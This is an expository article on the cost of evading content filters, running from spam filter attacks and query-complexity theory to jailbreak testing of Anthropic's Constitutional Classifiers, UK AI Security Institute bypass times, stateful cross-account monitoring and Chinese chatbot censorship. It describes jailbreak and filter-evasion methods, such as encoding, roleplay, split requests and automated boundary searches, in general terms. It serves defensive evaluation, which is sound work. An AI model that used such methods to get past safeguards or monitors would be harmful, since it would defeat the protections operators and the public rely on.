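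Because the score is a sum of word weights, words typical of legitimate mail offset words typical of spam. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is therefore enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But its most negative word weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Two words that strong would outweigh the evidence against the median message, while it would take eight of the strongest words to do the same against naive Bayes. A model trained only for accuracy on ordinary mail gives large weights to the words that are most informative in that mail, and a sender can add those words at will. In their analysis of manipulated data, Hennessy and Goodhart similarly predict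 that people will distort the most heavily weighted features first.

A spammer can exploit the large weights only after finding out which words have them. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through for each number of test messages sent beforehand.

| Test messages | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| A few thousand | 59 words (3,083 messages) | 20 words (4,262 messages) |
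| Over 60,000 | 29 words (61,982 messages) | 9 words (68,987 messages) |

The more accurate filter was slightly harder to get past without feedback but much easier with it, so the ranking of the two filters depends on how many queries the spammer can make. The figures without feedback also somewhat overstate how well a spammer would do, because they come from the best of several word lists. The best list for naive Bayes was the worst for maximum entropy, and getting past that filter would have taken 735 words from it. Words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam.

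Lowd and Meek point out that the value of a search depends on what the spammer does with the result. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable before a mailing of 10 million, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Likewise, sending 60,000 queries to a chatbot makes little sense for one forbidden answer, but more sense for finding a disguise that works on many requests.

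As a defense, they also trained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights. This raised the number of words a spammer had to add by 60% to 100%, but the retrained filter was more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They argue that making the verdict partly random would not help much, because a spammer can send each test message several times and average the results, while honest users would lose mail to the deliberate errors.

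Frequent retraining was the only response Lowd and Meek found effective. Words from the longest searches had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam among them disguised in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked 1.4% more disguised spam than it had originally blocked of plain spam, and maximum entropy blocked only 0.15% less. Retraining can therefore neutralise words the operator already has examples of. Whether it works in the long run depends on whether the operator is faster than the spammer, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

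### Evasion with few queries as a formal problem

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek turned the spammer's search into a mathematical problem. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to learn its verdict. A cost function *a(x)* states how much worse the message *x* is for the attacker than the message they would ideally send. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for instance, costs more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is

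MAC = min *a(x)* over all messages *x* that the filter passes.

The attacker must find a message with this cost, or one within a stated factor of it. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the number of queries the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, for example as its square, instead of doubling with each added feature. This definition refines the earlier condition that the disguised text must do the same harm as the original, by allowing some disguises to serve the attacker less well than others.

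For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, they prove that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimal cost. Where features are either present or absent, as words are, it can be extremely hard to work out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict, because the problem is NP-complete and no fast general method is known for such problems. Even without understanding the filter, though, an attacker can efficiently find a message that gets through at no more than twice the minimal cost, provided every change has the same cost.

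Some filters are hard to evade by sending queries. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker is given the worse one, they must find the other by luck or by trying every possible message. But such a filter would be useless for email because it would block nearly everything.

On the Hotmail filters, a search through a vocabulary of 23,000 words took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With vocabularies of 1,000 words, it took about 24,000 and 10,000. More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum cost, but 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy never found a starting point. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and say that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could use far fewer queries. A measured query count is an upper limit on what an attacker needs,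 and a better method could lower it, so a high count doesn't guarantee that evasion takes many queries.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory from linear filters to any filter whose blocked or passed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. One example is a detector that passes all network traffic within a certain distance of typical traffic. The paper proved that an attacker can still evade such a filter with a polynomial number of queries if the total change to an input is measured as the sum of the changes to each feature. Learning the filter's whole boundary can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker needs to find only one input that passes with little change.

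The result changes if the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance from the ideal message and the blocked region is convex. No efficient method can then guarantee finding a message that passes the filter and whose distance is within any fixed factor of the minimum. The difficulty of evasion thus depends on how the attacker weighs changes to the message as well as on the filter. These theorems do not cover classifiers built from language models, whose blocked and passed regions are unlikely to be convex. Nelson and colleagues add that, unlike in the theory, real attackers may not know which features a filter uses and have to write an actual email with the features they want.

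The same group's position paper, *Classifier Evasion*, describes queries as a second burden on the attacker, who uses up resources and attracts suspicion with each one. A proof that evasion takes many queries is therefore evidence of security if the operator can limit them. The group also asks how much easier evasion becomes if the filter returns more than a verdict. A linear filter with *D* features that returned its exact score would reveal all its weights in *D* + 1 queries.

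Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, study this question for language models. They measure the information *I*, in bits, that one response gives about whether an attack will succeed, and derive that bringing the chance of failure down to *ε* takes about

log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) / *I*

queries. For a 1% chance of failure, that is 664 queries at 0.01 bits per response and 66 at 0.1 bits. In their experiments on seven models, adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the user could read only the answer. They needed about a hundred when the user could also read the probabilities behind each word, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. Attacks that ignored the feedback gained nothing from the additional information.

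Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, but it can't be one. If a response fully settled a yes-or-no question, it would carry one bit and a single query would be enough, yet the formula gives 6.6 queries for a 1% chance of failure. It is a reasonable approximation when each response reveals very little, as in most of their tests. An operator can apply the idea by returning only a verdict when the filter blocks a request, although honest users would often like to know why.

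### Counting repeated attempts

Testers of language models now often allow many attempts per request and count the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *p* = 1%, where the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt is more effective.

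Nobody knows *p* in practice, so testers record a fixed number of attempts for each request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use a formula that works directly from the record. If *k* of *M* recorded attempts succeeded, then *N* of them picked at random include at least one success with probability

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*).

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. If the attempts come in random order, the *k* successes divide the failures into *k* + 1 runs of equal average length, so the first success comes on average at attempt

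(*M* + 1) / (*k* + 1).

Suppose 10 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded. An attacker who makes 10 attempts then has about a 67% chance of at least one success, and on average the first success comes around attempt 9.

The tester computes this for each request and then takes the average. Averaging the attempts first would hide how successes are spread across requests. Suppose that 1% of all attempts succeed. If every request has a 1% chance of success at each attempt, 100 attempts per request will break about 63% of the requests. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, 100 attempts per request will break only 1%.

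Zhang and colleagues tested two defences for Google's Gemma 2 9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against each defence. The first defence stopped 99.8% of the attempts, but 12 of the requests succeeded at least once. The second stopped 95.6%, and 10 requests succeeded at least once. That is roughly 20 harmful answers spread over 12 requests for the first defence, and roughly 440 concentrated on 10 requests for the second. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences. But a tester who tried each request only once would have expected the first defence to fail about a twentieth as often as the second, and would have concluded that it was far safer.

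The number of queries allowed can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 published methods the same number of queries to the target model and plotted their success against the number used. On one target, one method led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but after 100 the second led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a 32-point lead turn into a 50-point deficit when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. A success rate reported without the number of queries therefore doesn't establish which threat a defender should deal with first.

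Several papers combine success and effort into one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate counts an attack that succeeds at its first query the same as one that needs every query it is allowed, and proposes a score that falls with each extra step. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request, including failed attempts, by the success rate to get the expected effort per success. The ratio of this figure with and without a defence measures how much effort the defence adds.

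The ratio is modest in Xin and colleagues' adaptive test of OpenAI's moderation service. If the reported averages include failed searches, an attacker needed about 3.9 rounds per success with the filter and about 2.0 without it, a ratio of about 1.9.

Which count to use also depends on what the attacker wants. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes requests that succeed at least once from requests that succeed every time. If each attempt has a 50% chance, ten attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time but ten successes only 0.1% of the time. Operators are usually concerned with the first figure, which matters when one harmful answer is enough. The second matters more to someone who wants a reliable way of disguising requests to pass on to others.

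### What a difference in cost can diagnose

When nearly every request in a particular disguise gets through at the first attempt, the filter probably can't interpret that form at all. Reflex-Guard had this problem with encoded prompts until its developers added a decoding step. Limiting attempts would do little good because the attacker doesn't need repeated tries. The operator has to make the meaning detectable to the filter, either by normalising the input or by using a more capable model.

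A success that takes hundreds or thousands of varied attempts suggests that the filter is scoring the content of the requests and that the attacker is searching for versions that score just below its threshold. The searches against the Hotmail filters worked this way. In such cases, limiting attempts is useful, and so is better training if it makes those versions rarer. The count alone does not prove that this is happening, though, since a clumsy search also takes many attempts.

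Resending a blocked request unchanged does not help an attacker if the filter always returns the same verdict on the same input. If repetition gets the request through, the filter's verdict must be partly random. If the filter passes the text every time but only some attempts produce harmful answers, the randomness is in the target model.

Zhang and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, a self-check that stopped 99.8% of attempts, the target model judges each request while answering it, so every attempt gets a new verdict as well as a new answer. The second, Llama Guard 3 8B, is a separate classifier. When the team turned off random word choice in the target model, the number of requests that got past the self-check fell from 12 to 0. The number fell from 10 to 9 with Llama Guard and from 97 to 74 with no defence. Most of the self-check's failures on this model therefore depended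 on repeated random draws. On a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, 14 requests still got past the self-check without randomness, down from 25.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators screen requests in a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same request. They did not measure how much delay and computation this would add or how many harmless requests it would block. One weakness of a fixed verdict is that a request that gets through once will get through every time until the operator changes the filter.

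The formulas for repeated attempts assume that the attempts differ. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that they had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so they had recorded a single attempt 100 times. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count may mean that the attempts were identical, but it doesn't prove it, because a filter that blocks every attempt also returns the same stock refusal each time.

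Anyone reporting a query count should also say which part of the system the queries tested. When Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreak prompts to get past GuardrailAgent's similarity check, they allowed up to 20 rounds of changes per prompt. That works out to at most 124 rounds per prompt that passed the check, but up to 1,440 per prompt that worked on the target model. The rewording program could also read the similarity score after every round, which an outsider normally could not do.

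### What the counts leave out

Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one refusal in 100 as a harmful answer, and its errors are independent. A model that refuses all 100 attempts at each request would then appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues took 50 undisguised harmful requests that Llama 2 7B had refused when asked once, and sent each one to the model 100 times. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes after the repeats. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted only half as successes. Some of the rise in successes may be real, since the answers vary by chance, but some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The study has no human labels to settle how many were harmful.

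The gap between the same two judges was even wider for requests translated into languages with few speakers online. The success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% according to the other. When the team read one model's responses, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which would not help an attacker no matter how many queries they sent.

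Even a correctly labelled success may be of little use. Zhang and colleagues graded the harmful answers from their main test for specific, usable detail. On two of the three target models, only about a third of the requests counted as lost had produced an answer with such detail. The choice of judge also affected the results, since two automated judges agreed on only 87.6% of 310,000 responses.

The number of queries to the target also leaves out work the attacker does elsewhere. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed no queries to find the 112 words that defeated naive Bayes, because public collections of text were informative enough. Nelson and colleagues ask how many queries an attacker could avoid by training a similar filter and studying it offline. A study by He and colleagues counts calls to the attacker's own models separately from calls to the target, and finds that the method with the fewest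 target calls made many calls to the attacker's models. The study still uses target calls as the main budget, partly because operators can observe and restrict them through rate limits, warnings and account suspensions.

### Monitoring traffic in batches

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an automated search had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about $330 and 660,000 queries, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about $210 and 800,000 queries. The institute says these sums leave out most of the effort. Its staff spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with their help.

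The institute also ran the search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It expects that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. At an illustrative limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years, or 660 accounts one day. The low price per query is therefore a poor guide to what the search would cost someone who had to keep replacing accounts.

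Both classifiers judged one interaction at a time. The conference paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* notes that they flagged many of the queries during the search, but a flag on one query did not affect how they judged the next. The institute doubts that improving such classifiers will be enough and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A search that involves hundreds of thousands of related queries should be much easier to detect than the one query that finally works.

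Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. A stateless classifier computes its verdict on query *x<sub>t</sub>* from that query alone, as *C(x<sub>t</sub>)*. A stateful classifier also uses a record *S* of earlier queries,

*C<sub>s</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

and then updates the record. The main design decision is what to record. Keeping a history for each account is simple, but an attacker can open many accounts.

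*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works across accounts. It was designed for a related problem, in which attackers divide a harmful task among accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. In tests on hacking tasks, a standard monitor set to raise few false alarms caught such divided tasks only about 20% of the time.

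Their monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness in the usual way. It then uses an embedding model, as Reflex-Guard does, to add the conversation to the cluster of earlier conversations closest in meaning. Comparing each request with a summary of every cluster takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. When a request looks suspicious, or several moderately suspicious conversations from different users have gathered in the same cluster, a language model examines the related conversations together and classifies whether they belong to one harmful project. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

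In simulated traffic, the monitor caught divided tasks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. During two months of testing by people with full access to its design, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same disguise on different accounts. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Their simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large public service probably has far more.

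Sabolić and colleagues built a version of this monitor and were the first to test one against repeated automated searches. They used 35 harmful requests and two published search methods, one allowed 250,000 queries per request and the other 9,600. They counted a search as successful once the filter let a disguised request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. Adding the stateful check to a stateless classifier cut the first method's success rate from 77% to 0% and the second's from 80% to 9% (from 28 requests to 3). They also found that adaptive attackers could still defeat the stateful classifier.

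Those runs contained no traffic from other users, which probably made the related queries easier to group. In separate runs with real prompts from public chat collections, the stateful version blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier alone. Once the monitor has judged a cluster harmful, it blocks every later query in that cluster, including harmless questions on a similar subject. Better instructions for the model that judges the clusters might lower the 3.5% rate, but Sabolić and colleagues left this to later work.

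## Human red-team tests of trained classifiers

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission and may try anything. They can invent a new way to disguise a request after watching how the system responds, and work on it for days. A fixed set of prompts contains only the disguises its makers thought of, and an automated search uses only the methods its programmers gave it. The hours red-teamers spend also indicate how much skilled labour a successful attack takes.

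Human red-team tests also find faults that no classifier benchmark would include. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant in a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seemed to have defeated the company's filters completely. The cause was a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

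### Training on written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for its own models. Their developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. The developers create variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combining these changes. Each variant keeps its original label, so the classifier learns to give *x* and *x′* the same verdict when only the wording differs. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones. A large pool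 of harmless text helps keep false positives down. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when they were larger, had more training data, or had trained on more kinds of transformation. A prompt disguised in a way unlike any in the training data can still get through.

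The first generation had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the request and also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the target model. The output classifier read only the answer. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read answers as the model wrote them.

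### The first tests

Anthropic ran its first large test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants received a description of the filters and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers across a whole subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps and could not check the answers.

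The team graded attempts against a list of key points drawn from a model without safeguards, which had answered the same questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as that model's average answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required the same level of detail as the model without safeguards, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all their reports combined.

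The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. The test showed that a very strict filter could withstand months of attack, but not whether a filter that refused few enough requests to be usable could do the same.

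Many of the best-scoring reports also scored well because of the grading. Some participants paraphrased a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the key points. Sharma and colleagues think the grading greatly overrated the usefulness of many of these answers. In the terms used earlier, the paraphrase had lowered *h* as well as *s*. When the team sent a sample of the participants' prompts to the model without safety training, only about 16% produced a successful answer. Safety training reduced that to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

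Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. These two figures are often cited alongside the 3,000-hour figure, but the bounty participants never attacked this version.

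Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, describes a public demonstration of a system of this kind in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included encoding, roleplay framing and replacing harmful words with harmless ones. People had already used the same kinds of disguise against spam filters and in benchmarks.

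The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while a company that noticed a real attack could retrain them or investigate the account. Even so, participants found a strategy within a week that got answers to all the test questions, although the automated tests had suggested that no single transformation could.

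### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. They could also evade the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer.

The second weakness is a practical form of the rewriting argument about output filters. In that argument's guessing game, a filter that also reads the request sees the word list, so it can decode "chair" as "tulip". Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then checks the answer in the context of that request as the model generates it. This also helps against split requests, because the model often has to put the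 pieces together in its answer.

Such disguises also make the target model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of hard science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the disguises. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between those two scores because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

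In human tests, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the older pair of classifiers. Reading prompts and answers together may not explain all of the difference. The older system checked answers with a smaller model, so the exchange classifier was also more capable. It used 50% more compute for filtering. The two systems also protected different target models, although the team doubts that this mattered much.

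### A cascade and a probe

To reduce the computing required, the team arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses only some extra computing and does not stop the user. Suppose the first classifier uses a third as much computing as the second and passes on 10% of exchanges. The cascade then uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computing as running the larger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

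The next step was to make the first stage add almost no computation. A language model represents each token internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score *z<sub>t</sub>* for token *t*, just as the linear spam filters added up the weights of words. The target model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to compute the weighted sum. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

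Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the probe averages them over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless.

Training has to deal with another difficulty, which is that each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half for that paragraph, because half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". The team instead weights the error at each position in proportion to

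exp(*z<sub>t</sub>* / *τ*),

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is now the averaged score and *τ* is a constant, set to 1. A position that scores 4 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −2. The probe can treat the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless answer is very costly.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The decision uses a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This combination did better on recorded attacks than either part alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. As with Yang's safety layers, a second filter is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional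 Classifiers* adds that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than text, which is plausible, but the published tests don't measure this separately.

### Results of the later tests

Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
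|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving relative to the first design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

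The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in December 2025 when the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged, including any requests that were correctly flagged. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which the final system refuses about a third less than the first design and slightly more than the two in between.

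The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost because there were so few failures. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first design, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures between them about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce an advantage that large over the first design only about 4.5% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent, although one skilled tester may account for several failures.

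Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Testers of the first design had found four in 695,000 queries, and reported taking 27 hours each on average. At the same rate per query, the 198,000 queries in the final test would turn up none about a third of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a stronger system but not strong evidence for one by itself.

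Red-team results can depend heavily on who does the testing, as they did for the two-stage cascade. No bounty participant found a strategy that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search, described in the previous section, also succeeded against classifiers that had withstood most human testers.

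### Hours to bypass

The UK AI Security Institute has tested systems from several companies, so its results give a wider view than Anthropic's tests of its own filters. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

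Protection varied just as much within a single system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report from April 2026, says that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version stopped the attack. In separate tests of the biology safeguards, experts got the model itself to fail, but a classifier caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious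 jailbreaks its outside testers had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed known problems, but it is weaker evidence about attacks nobody had tried.

Hours are easier to interpret than a success rate on a fixed set of prompts, because they bear directly on who could carry out an attack. But they are a crude measure, as Davies acknowledges. They leave out the work behind what the experts already know. The 10-minute attack used a published weakness, while the 7-hour one required a new method, so the 40-fold difference partly reflects the extra time it takes to invent a method rather than look one up. Once someone publishes the new method, the next attacker may need only minutes. The institute's experts also improve their tools over time, which would reduce the hours even if a defence stayed the same.

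Comparing the institute's 7 hours with the 30 hours that led to the one serious failure of Anthropic's final system does not establish which defence was better, because the people, the questions and the standard of success all differed. The 30-hour figure is also a participant's own estimate.

The institute attributes the longer times mainly to the work companies put into their safeguards. In a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks.

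### Questions, rewards and subjects

Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends heavily on its hardest question. In Anthropic's first programme, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and only four on the hardest. Replacing one or two questions could have changed the headline result even with the same filter. A real attacker may also be able to find the answer to the hardest question elsewhere.

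Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, meant only as an illustration, of why partial protection still helps. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, a figure taken from their most successful participant. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a disguise that works on one step will often work on the next.

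Rewards also affect what testers look for. The first programme paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to go further. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. For the two cascades, it raised the maximum to $35,000, paid extra for detail, and paid less for strategies that answered fewer questions. Testers also received sample questions with their grading lists. These changes encouraged the attacks that matter most but may have discouraged people from reporting narrower ones, so the counts for the newer and older systems are harder to compare. A state or criminal group might spend far more on an attack than any of these prizes.

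Most published effort concerns weapons of mass destruction, where the possible harm is greatest and relatively few ordinary users need the forbidden details. Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work. Anthropic set the hacking classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block a wide "safety margin" of requests, including many it considers harmless and would prefer to allow. Those classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that do not involve malware. An operator can therefore infer very little from a long bypass time for biology about how well the same model resists requests for help with a scam.

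Companies and outsiders do not always agree on what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for hacking jailbreaks. The score depends on how much more a jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Even a jailbreak that completely defeats the filter scores 0 if it adds nothing to existing tools.

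## Filters in public use

In most of the tests described so far, researchers could run the filters themselves or had help from the company that owned the system. With a chatbot in ordinary use, an outsider sees only the request and the reply. The reply "I can't help with that" could come from a keyword list, a classifier or the target model's own training, so an outside researcher has to work out what kind of safeguard produced it.

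### Keyword censorship in Chinese chatbots

Chinese law requires chatbot providers to keep out content the government forbids. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for the filters that providers use to comply. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to be sensitive, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each service's web page five times, always in a new chat.

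The team also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, which let them distinguish a filter from a refusal by the model. If the server returned an error before the model had produced any text or begun a web search, they counted it as an input block. If an answer began to arrive and the page then replaced it with an error, they counted it as an output block. For example, Qwen answered "Who is the leader of China?" correctly, but the page displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen label these errors as content filtering in the traffic, but Doubao and Baidu-Chat do not, so the team relied there on indirect signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

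Every question that a service blocked at the input contained a combination of keywords that triggered the block when sent alone. This suggests a keyword filter, although a semantic classifier could also block a bare list of sensitive terms. Four of the services blocked the same questions at the input in all five rounds, which is consistent with either a fixed keyword list or a deterministic classifier. The differences between languages are better evidence of keyword filtering. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked identical sets of questions in the two Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English and usually answered them in full in Chinese. A semantic classifier should treat translations more consistently, so separate word lists for each language are the more likely explanation.

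Output blocks were much less consistent. Across the services, 349 questions had an answer blocked at least once, but only 29 of them had one blocked in all five rounds. The filter may still be consistent, because the model writes a different answer each time and only some answers contain a forbidden term. DeepSeek blocked its answer to the question about China's leader in at least four of the five rounds in every language, since a correct answer has to name Xi Jinping. That answer is harmless even by the government's standards, so blocking it is the same kind of mistake as blocking a patient's question about Viagra.

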